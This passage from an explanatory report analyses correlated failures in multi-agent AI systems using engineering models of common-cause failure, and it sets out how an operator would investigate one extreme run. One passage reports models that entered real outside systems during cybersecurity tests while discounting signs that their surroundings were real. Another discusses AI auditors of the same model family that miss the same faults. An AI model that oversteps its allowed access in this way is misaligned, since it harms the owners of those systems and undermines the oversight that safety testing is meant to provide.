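Most of the dependence between the agents' failures remained when they used different models. Joint failures exceeded the rate predicted under independence by 21.6 percentage points when both agents used the same model. Substituting Gemma lowered the excess to 19.1 points, a reduction of about 12%.

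Some of this excess may come from the handoff, because a second agent that receives bad work is likely to fail too. In a smaller test, Grok 4.5 went first and failed in 1.7% of missions. Mistral Small, working second, failed in 5.9%, compared with 37% when it followed another copy of itself. It failed in all 33 missions in which Grok had failed.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also had two agents work in parallel, without seeing each other's output, to rule out the handoff as the only source of the dependence. The odds ratio was still about 155 for two copies of the same model and 18.5 for models from different vendors. These ratios are lower than in the handoff, which suggests that passing on bad work adds to the dependence, but the researchers did not measure how much.

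A third arrangement, in which three agents voted, provided a check on the method. Two of the agents always used Mistral Small, while the third agent's model changed. The dependence between those two did not change significantly in any of 15 comparisons, so a general change in the servers or the mix of missions is unlikely to explain the main result.

### Difficult inputs and nested labels

Two agents can fail together without sharing a model or exchanging any work, because some tasks are hard for both. The missions came from six generators. If every model failed all the missions from two generators and succeeded on the rest, any two agents would fail together on about a third of missions, and neither would ever fail alone.

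Li tested this explanation with six open models on the two-stage network-traffic task described earlier. A stage failed if the model's set of plausible answers didn't include the right one, and Li calibrated the sets so that this happened in about 5% of cases. Li then compared the correlation between the two stages when one model handled both, when different models handled each, and when the second-stage results were shuffled so that they no longer matched the traffic from the first stage.

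| Type of attack | Same model | Different models | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing a network for weaknesses | 0.513 | 0.509 | 0.006 |
| Denial of service | 0.013 | 0.028 | −0.004 |

For probing attacks, changing the model had almost no effect on the correlation, while shuffling the inputs removed it, so Li traced the dependence to inputs that were difficult at both stages. However, all six models had learned from the same labelled examples, so a gap in those examples could make an input look difficult for every model. For denial-of-service attacks, there was hardly any dependence.

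Li had first reached the opposite conclusion, that sharing a model increased the dependence, but that was with the earlier design whose two answers were the same under different names. Labels that overlap in this way can create a correlation by themselves. Suppose one label is broad and the other narrow, and that missing the broad one always means missing the narrow one. If these failures have probabilities $p_c$ and $p_f$, their correlation is

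$$\sqrt{\frac{p_c(1-p_f)}{p_f(1-p_c)}}.$$

If every run that fails the first step is also labeled as failing the second, the correlation between the two labels is 0.89 at failure rates of 4% and 5%, and exactly 1 if the rates are equal. Shuffling would not reveal that the labels are nested, because it removes the correlation whether it comes from nested labels or from difficult inputs. An investigator has to check separately that the second step can succeed when the first one fails. A grader that marks every step after an error as wrong would create the same kind of artificial dependence in an agent run.

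### Why the two experiments differ

Bhardwaj and colleagues found that sharing a model increases dependence. Li found no such increase, but the agents in Li's design shared less. In the parallel and voting arrangements that Bhardwaj and colleagues tested, two copies of one model received the same mission, with settings that limited variation in their answers, so the second copy nearly repeated the first. Li's two stages answered different questions, and Li trained a separate add-on to the model for each. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that their substitute models differed from Mistral Small in ability as well as identity, and they suggest an experiment with different models that fail equally often.

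The two experiments' results are also closer than their conclusions suggest. In Li's probing task, the covariance between the two stages was 0.018 when one model did both. The estimated contribution of sharing a model was 0.0002, with a 95% interval from −0.0057 to 0.0053. In the handoff experiment, 12% of the dependence disappeared when Gemma replaced Mistral Small. The same share of Li's covariance would be about 0.002, which is well inside the interval, so Li's data cannot rule out an effect of the same relative size. In both experiments, most of the dependence remained when the agents or stages used different models, so an operator who adds a checker from another company should still expect it to miss many of the same errors.

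### Common failures and rare extremes

The agent experiments measured failures that were common enough to count. Each agent in the main handoff experiment failed in at least a third of missions, and each of Li's stages failed in about one case in twenty. These failures may have different causes from a disaster that happens once in 10,000 missions. A set of 6,000 missions would have a 55% chance of containing no such disaster.

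These experiments also did not score how bad a failure was. A mission in which both agents miscalculate a small refund counts the same as one in which both approve an enormous fraudulent payment. Most of the comparisons involved only two steps or two agents, and pairwise data cannot determine the risk for three or more. Knight and Leveson came closest to studying an extreme, because they recorded inputs on which as many as eight programs failed. But each of those cases involved a single input, whereas a disastrous agent run can involve hundreds of decisions that build on each other.

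An operator can test a suspected cause of extreme runs directly by creating it on purpose. For example, the operator could run the 200-step agent 100 times in a test environment and disable a tool in half of the runs, chosen at random. If those runs average 21 failed steps and the others average one, a broken tool is enough to produce an extreme run. The experiment would not show how often the tool breaks in normal use. It also would not show whether the tool was broken in the run that first caused concern, so the operator would have to investigate that run separately.

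## How reliability engineers investigate unexpected failures

An experiment can show that a broken tool is enough to ruin a run, but an operator still has to find out what caused a particular disastrous run. Nuclear engineers have worked on similar problems for decades. A reactor has several copies of its important pumps and generators, and engineers worry most about the copies failing together. Such failures are rare, so there are few examples to study. Rausand and Lundteigen's lecture slides, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, date the first guideline on modelling them to the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Engineers now estimate how often copies fail together, and they revise the estimate when they find that the cause of a new failure could have affected the other copies too.

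### The beta factor

Suppose a safety system has two channels, either of which can do the job alone, and each fails 1% of the time when needed. If the failures are independent, both channels fail in 1 case in 10,000. The beta factor, $\beta$, is the share of a channel's failures that comes from a cause shared with its backup. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, suggests using it to model common-cause failures. If each channel fails with probability q, then

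$$P(\text{both fail})\approx \beta q+\big[(1-\beta)q\big]^2.$$

The first term is the probability that a shared cause makes both channels fail, and the second is the probability that separate failures coincide. With a beta factor of 5%, the terms are 0.0005 and 0.00009, so both channels fail in about 1 case in 1,700. Shared causes account for about 85% of these double failures, although they produce only 5% of each channel's failures.

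| Beta factor | Both of two channels fail | All of three channels fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.5% | 1 in 6,700 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 46% | 1 in 216 | 1 in 217 |
| 100% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

A third channel makes the system a hundred times safer if failures are independent but barely helps if the beta factor is 5% or more. In the second case, engineers have to reduce the shared causes to improve the system.

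In the model, a shared cause makes every channel fail. This would fit agent runs poorly, because all 200 steps would fail whenever a shared cause occurred. Engineers also use a binomial failure rate model, in which a shock gives each component the same chance of failing. The earlier two-group example works this way, with a shock that hits 5% of runs and gives each step in those runs a 10.5% chance of failing.

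### Estimating shared failures from past events

With enough records of a two-channel system, engineers can estimate the beta factor by counting. If $n_1$ events disabled one channel and $n_2$ disabled both, the estimate is

$$\hat\beta=\frac{2n_2}{n_1+2n_2}.$$

For example, 190 single failures and five double failures make 200 failures, of which 10, or 5%, occurred in pairs. With only five double failures, the 95% interval is wide, from about 2% to 11%.

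A single plant rarely has even five double failures. Analysts therefore take the average share of common-cause failures from a database covering many plants and multiply it by the plant's own failure rate. This works only if common-cause failures make up a similar share of all failures at that plant as at the others.

For a new design with no failure record, IEC 61508 provides a checklist that awards points for precautions such as separating the channels physically or building them differently. More points give a lower beta factor, but never zero. This estimate is based on engineering judgement rather than measurement of the system.

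An operator of AI agents could use the counting method by recording whether the checker missed each error a worker makes. Testing the checker on errors from unrelated agents would show how many misses to expect without a shared cause.

### Root causes and coupling factors

When a component fails, engineers look for the root cause, which explains why it failed, and the coupling factor, which explains how the same cause could affect other components. Suppose a pump fails because a technician used the wrong lubricant, which is the root cause. If the same maintenance procedure covers a second pump, that procedure is the coupling factor, and the second pump may be about to fail even though it still runs.

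Analysts group similar components to decide which ones to examine together. The similarities can include purpose, manufacturer, maintenance and environment, according to guidance used in a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). US event records also list a cause for each failure, such as a design error, inadequate maintenance or extreme environmental stress.

For the forgetfulness bug in Anthropic's coding agent, the root cause was a programming mistake and the coupling factor was a software release that unrelated users shared. Better testing might have caught the mistake. Giving the release to a few users first would have limited how many sessions the mistake could affect, even before anyone understood it.

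Finding the cause of one failure can greatly change the estimated risk of another. In the two-channel example with a beta factor of 5%, if the first channel has failed, the chance that the second has also failed is about 6%. If investigators find a cause that could only affect the first channel, such as a scratched part, the chance drops back to about 1%. If they find the wrong lubricant and know that the second pump received it too, the chance may be close to 100%.

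When the NRC assesses a plant deficiency that could have affected every redundant component in a system, it adjusts the probability of a common-cause failure. According to its guidance, this adjustment often contributes substantially to the assessed risk. *Common-Cause Failure Treatment in Event Assessment* (Kelly, Shen and colleagues, 2010) proposes a model for such cases, including equipment failures that accompany poor maintenance practices. Analysts put the observed failure into the plant's risk model and calculate how close the plant came to a serious accident.

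### Beta factors for AI agents

Researchers have recently applied these models to groups of AI agents. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, studied a system that reads a chemical's official web page and lists its hazard statements. Three models read the same page, and a voter keeps each statement that most of them report. If $\Phi$ is the chance that at least two models fail and $\theta_V$ is the chance that the voter fails, then

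$$P(\text{system fails})=\theta_V+(1-\theta_V)\,\Phi.$$

Adding models can reduce $\Phi$ but not $\theta_V$, because every answer passes through the voter.

The researchers ran each model ten times on nine substances. For substances with several hazard statements, GPT-5-mini failed in none of 70 runs, Gemini-2.5-Flash in 7 of 69, and the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B in 30 of 70. The ranges below come from varying the statistical assumptions and do not include sampling error.

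| System | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|
| Best model alone | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Middle model alone | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Vote, voter fails 0.1% of the time | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| Same vote, all of the best model's failures shared | 3.6% to 7.2% |
| Vote, voter fails 5% of the time | 8.3% to 10.8% |

Voting protected the system from its worst model but did not clearly beat the best one. Tunctürk and colleagues tried values from 0 to 100% for the share of failures the models had in common, rather than estimating it. The choice made little difference because they defined the share as a fraction of the best model's failures, which were rare.

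This definition leaves out the more serious possibility that the two weaker models fail together and outvote the best one. Qwen's 30 failures came from three substances, and Gemini's seven all came from a fourth. If Gemini had failed on one of Qwen's substances instead, the vote would have been wrong in about seven of 70 runs, rather than the one observed. With only seven substances in this group, the lack of overlap could easily be luck.

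Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, ask how often an AI auditor will miss a fault for the same reason as the agent it audits. They start from a published finding that nine language-model judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent judges. If the judges' errors have a correlation of $\rho$, then n judges are worth

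$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, so the finding implies a correlation of about 0.44. Ghanem and Al-Bander then assume that each judge misses 10% of faults, and that every miss is either common to all judges or independent. With a miss rate of p, their equations reduce to

$$\beta=\frac{\rho}{1-p+\rho p},$$

which gives a beta factor of about 0.46. They contrast this with the 0.005 to 0.05 that IEC 61508 expects for diverse programmable electronics.

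The assumed miss rate hardly affects the result, since the beta factor would be 0.44 at a miss rate of 1% and 0.53 at 30%. The assumption that misses are either shared by every judge or independent matters much more. It implies that all nine judges miss the same 4.6% of faults and that adding judges would not catch them. If the difficulty of faults instead varies smoothly, following a beta distribution with the same average and correlation, all nine miss only about 0.9%, and adding judges keeps reducing that share. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore describe their estimate of the misses shared by every judge as an upper bound. They also acknowledge that the judges were scoring generated text, not auditing agents.

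The comparison with electronics is also loose. The IEC 61508 method covers hardware failures, many of which come from a random fault in one part. A language model has no parts that wear out, so we should expect more of its errors to come from its training or inputs, which other models may share.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate that an internal audit by an agent from the same model family would find and report only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. The figure follows from two numbers they chose, a beta factor of 0.90 and a 60% chance that the audit team reports what it finds. They say the calculation is not evidence about any deployed agent.

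### An error in a tolerance formula

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, propose having several agents vote on each small action in a task to keep errors to at most 3.4 per million actions, a standard from manufacturing. If each of 13 agents errs 5% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority errs about once in a million actions.

To allow for correlation, they suppose that all the agents share a single outcome with probability $\rho$ and act independently otherwise:

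$$P(\text{vote wrong})=(1-\rho)\,P_{\text{ind}}+\rho\,p.$$

Here p is the error rate of one agent and $P_{\text{ind}}$ is the error rate of the vote under independence. A correlation of 0.01 adds 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 to the vote's error rate, so the vote is wrong about 5 times in 10,000, roughly 150 times the target. Yet Patel and colleagues conclude that the system can tolerate a correlation of about 0.99.

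Their formula for the largest tolerable correlation gives one minus the right answer. If T is the target, solving the equation above gives

$$\rho_{\max}=\frac{T-P_{\text{ind}}}{p-P_{\text{ind}}},$$

which is about 0.00005 for 13 agents. Their example of 0.99 uses eleven agents, which would miss the target with no correlation at all, since even independent errors would produce 5.8 wrong votes per million.

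Patel and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.08 between agents from different model families. By their equation, the vote would then be wrong about 4 times in 1,000, which is one-twelfth the error rate of a single agent but more than 1,000 times the target.

The exact figures depend on how the errors are shared. If the difficulty of actions varies smoothly, again following a beta distribution, a correlation of 0.01 produces only about 13 wrong votes per million, which is still four times the target. A correlation of 0.08 produces about 2 per 1,000.

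Patel and colleagues also found that voting failed when a task was ambiguous or needed specialised knowledge that none of the agents had. All the agents share these causes of failure, so adding more agents of the same kind would not remove them.

### What the records add

A beta factor measures what proportion of failures is due to shared causes, but it doesn't identify those causes. To find them, investigators have to read the records of individual runs. Wang and colleagues had an AI model read the full record of each of the 95 failed runs mentioned earlier and identify the earliest error whose consequences led to the final failure.

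The same visible problem often had different origins. The annotator labelled 44 runs with "incorrect verification", meaning that a check had approved something wrong. Of these, 16 began with a poor decision, 16 with an invented fact or result, six with a garbled handoff between agents, four with a misread observation and two with a defective task description. A checker that demanded a source for every claim could catch an invented fact. But if the checker had received the wrong task, it would have to compare that task with the user's original request to find the error.

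Human annotators had marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs. In 37 of them, Wang and colleagues placed the origin earlier, usually because a plan or list of facts already contained the false assumption behind the marked mistake. In 11 runs they placed it later, mostly because the agents had repaired the marked mistake and then failed for another reason.

The origin of an error also affects which remedy will work. Wang and colleagues, using an AI model to assess the records, judged that returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, they judged that the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule for stopping, so the restored agent would repeat it. Agents responded to trouble in 34 runs, usually with a retry or a new plan, but no response fully removed the error. The researchers did not compare the model's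 assessments with human annotations or rerun the agents with the remedies in place.

The evidence for the content-filter crashes described earlier is firmer. Wang and colleagues noticed the same ending in several runs, then searched the raw text of all 184 runs for it. All 26 crashes occurred in the 58 runs by one multi-agent system, and none occurred in the other system's 126 runs. The crashed runs had different questions but the same kind of coordinating agent. Counting failed steps would not have revealed this pattern. Fixing the crash might not have saved every run, though, because in eight of the runs they annotated, a separate error preceded the fault in the surrounding software.

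Several rare disasters can also share a condition that isn't obvious from any one of them. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic also faulted the models for discounting evidence that their surroundings were real.

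The four incidents shared a misconfiguration, so multiplying their small probabilities as if they were independent would greatly exaggerate how unlikely they were. They also provide much less evidence of how often test environments fail than four independent incidents would. They are better evidence of how the models behave once an environment has failed. Correcting the connection removes the misconfiguration but does not change the models' behaviour, so a different configuration mistake could lead to similar incidents.

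### Bounding the risk without independence

While the cause is still unknown, an operator may want a limit on the risk that holds for any kind of dependence. The Fréchet limits provide one using only the failure rate of each step. If each of N steps fails with probability $\varepsilon$, then

$$\max(0,\;1-N\varepsilon)\;\le\;P(\text{no step fails})\;\le\;1-\varepsilon.$$

The chance of success is highest when all the failures fall in the same runs, and lowest when they are spread across as many runs as possible.

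| Steps, each failing 1% of the time | Lowest possible success rate | Success rate if independent | Highest possible success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 90.4% | 99% |
| 50 | 50% | 60.5% | 99% |
| 200 | 0% | 13.4% | 99% |

The limits are useful for ten steps but nearly useless for 200. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that the lower limit is zero whenever the average reliability of m components is below 1 − 1/m, which is 75% for a system of four components.

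For very bad runs, Markov's inequality plays the same role. If runs average two failed steps, at most 2/10, or 20%, of them can have ten or more. Runs reach this limit if one in five has exactly ten failures and the rest have none. If the variance of the failure count is also known to be 2.0, as it would be if steps failed independently, Cantelli's inequality lowers the limit to 3%. The independent-step model gives 0.004%, so its low estimate depends mostly on assuming independence, not on the average and variance.

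An operator with many complete runs can do better by counting the bad ones directly. If one run out of 1,000 has ten failures, the 95% upper limit on how often such runs occur is about 0.47%. This requires no assumption about the steps within a run, but the runs must be independent and representative of future use.

Bhardwaj and colleagues offer a more detailed method for systems with a few components. They measure how often components succeed or fail together, place confidence limits around those rates, and then search all joint distributions that fit within the limits. The lowest system success rate among those distributions is a lower bound at the chosen confidence level. The range of 73% to 96% for Li's three steps, described earlier, came from a similar calculation with exact pairwise rates.

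In a four-stage system, the lower bound was 24.55% when the researchers used ten measured rates, one for each stage and one for each of the six pairs of stages. Adding the rates for the four possible triples raised it to 41.16%. The number of combinations doubles with every added component, so the method is impractical to apply directly to a 200-step run, but an operator could divide the run into four stages of 50 steps and record which stages contained a failure.

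Fitting a standard model of dependence gives a narrower range but can mislead. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that if the model has the wrong form, more data shrinks the confidence interval around the wrong value. With enough data, the interval will almost never contain the true reliability, and nothing in the calculation will show that the model is wrong.

### Investigating one extreme run

Suppose an operator has 1,000 runs of the 200-step agent, with an average of two failed steps per run, and the grader reports 13 failed steps in one run.

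The operator should preserve the record before restarting anything. The record includes the agent's transcript, every tool's output, the files the agent changed, the server logs, and the exact versions of the model, instructions and software. Temporary files and logs may disappear within days. The operator should also keep the records of ordinary runs to compare with the bad one.

The next step is to check the grader. Suppose two people re-score the run and find that one of the 13 failures was a correct answer in an unexpected format, which leaves 12. Re-scoring only the worst run would bias the comparison, because grader errors may also have added or hidden failures in ordinary runs. The reviewers should score a random sample of other runs by the same rule, ideally without knowing which run prompted the review. They should also look for crashes, lost connections and answers that the surrounding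 software produced.

If the grading is correct, the operator can calculate the probability of such an extreme result. Under the independent-step model, the worst of 1,000 runs has 12 or more failed steps only about 0.1% of the time, so the model is in serious doubt. A higher failure rate across all runs cannot explain the result, because the average is still two failed steps per run. The task may be unusually hard, so the operator repeats it twice, with the precautions described earlier. If the repeats have one and three failed steps, the task's difficulty is very unlikely to explain the run with 12.

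The transcript suggests a more specific cause. At step 60, the agent's login to a search tool expired, and from then on the tool returned empty pages instead of error messages. Eleven of the 12 failures came after that point. An investigator who looks for something odd in a long transcript will usually find it, so the operator searches the logs of all 1,000 runs for expired logins to test this explanation.

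Suppose the search finds 19 other runs with the same problem, averaging 4.6 failed steps, compared with 1.94 in runs where the login stayed valid. Their logins typically expired late, around step 160, so most of the 19 were not extreme. About 1% of their steps failed before the login expired, and 8% failed afterwards. Late steps may be harder in any run, however, so the operator also checks them in runs where the login stayed valid. If only 1% of those fail, the expired login becomes the leading explanation.

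To test this explanation, the operator makes 20 new runs in a test environment. In ten of them, chosen at random, the login expires at step 60. In the other ten, the software renews it. If the explanation is right, the first group should average about 12 failed steps and the second about two. A difference that large would be clear even with only 20 runs.

The operator then repairs the login in ordinary use. Waiting to see whether extreme runs stop would take thousands of runs, so the operator can more quickly check whether the empty pages have disappeared and the failure rate late in runs has fallen to 1%. The operator should also look for the coupling factor, such as a shared login service. If fifty other agents use the same service, they may all lose their search tool within the same hour.

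Finally, the operator revises the model. In the revised model, steps fail 1% of the time with a valid login and 8% without one, so a run whose login expires at step 60 should average about 12 failures. The extreme run is no longer surprising given its login history. The operator should also test the model on new runs, because it was built from the old ones. If the number of failures still varies more than the model predicts among runs with valid logins, at least one other cause remains.

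### When to act before the evidence is conclusive

This investigation could take weeks, and the agent may cause more damage in the meantime. Suppose that $\pi$ is the probability that the shared cause is real, L is the loss it would cause during the investigation, and C is the cost of a precaution that would prevent this loss. The precaution is worth taking if

$$\pi L>C.$$

For example, suppose an agent makes 500 runs a day, and a run as bad as the one under investigation costs $50,000. If a shared cause makes one run in 1,000 this bad, the expected loss is $25,000 a day. Having a person approve the agent's most expensive actions might cost $2,000 a day. If this would prevent the loss, it is worth doing if the probability that a shared cause exists is above 8%.

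One bad run can be enough to reach that level. In the earlier Bayesian example, a single run with ten failures was 3.5 to 10 times as likely with a shared cause as without one. An operator who initially thought a shared cause had a 10% chance should raise that to between 28% and 53%, and should act. An operator who started at 1% should raise it to between 3% and 9%. The decision is then close, and spending a day checking the logs may be more useful than taking an immediate precaution.

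Nuclear regulators also act on a single event when its cause could have affected the backups. But the NRC report on component groups warns that analysts can overestimate the potential for common-cause failure, which may distort safety decisions. An unnecessary safeguard costs money and can itself fail. In the chemical-hazard system, a voter that failed 5% of the time largely erased voting's advantage over the middle model.

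The best early precautions are therefore easy to apply and reverse, such as a spending limit, fewer simultaneous runs or human approval for deletions. A permanent redesign can usually wait for the retest. If the next bad run could destroy data that has no backup or damage somebody else's systems, even a small chance of a shared cause justifies stopping the agent. The operator should save the records before changing anything, and should introduce permanent fixes one at a time where possible, to learn from the retest which ones worked.
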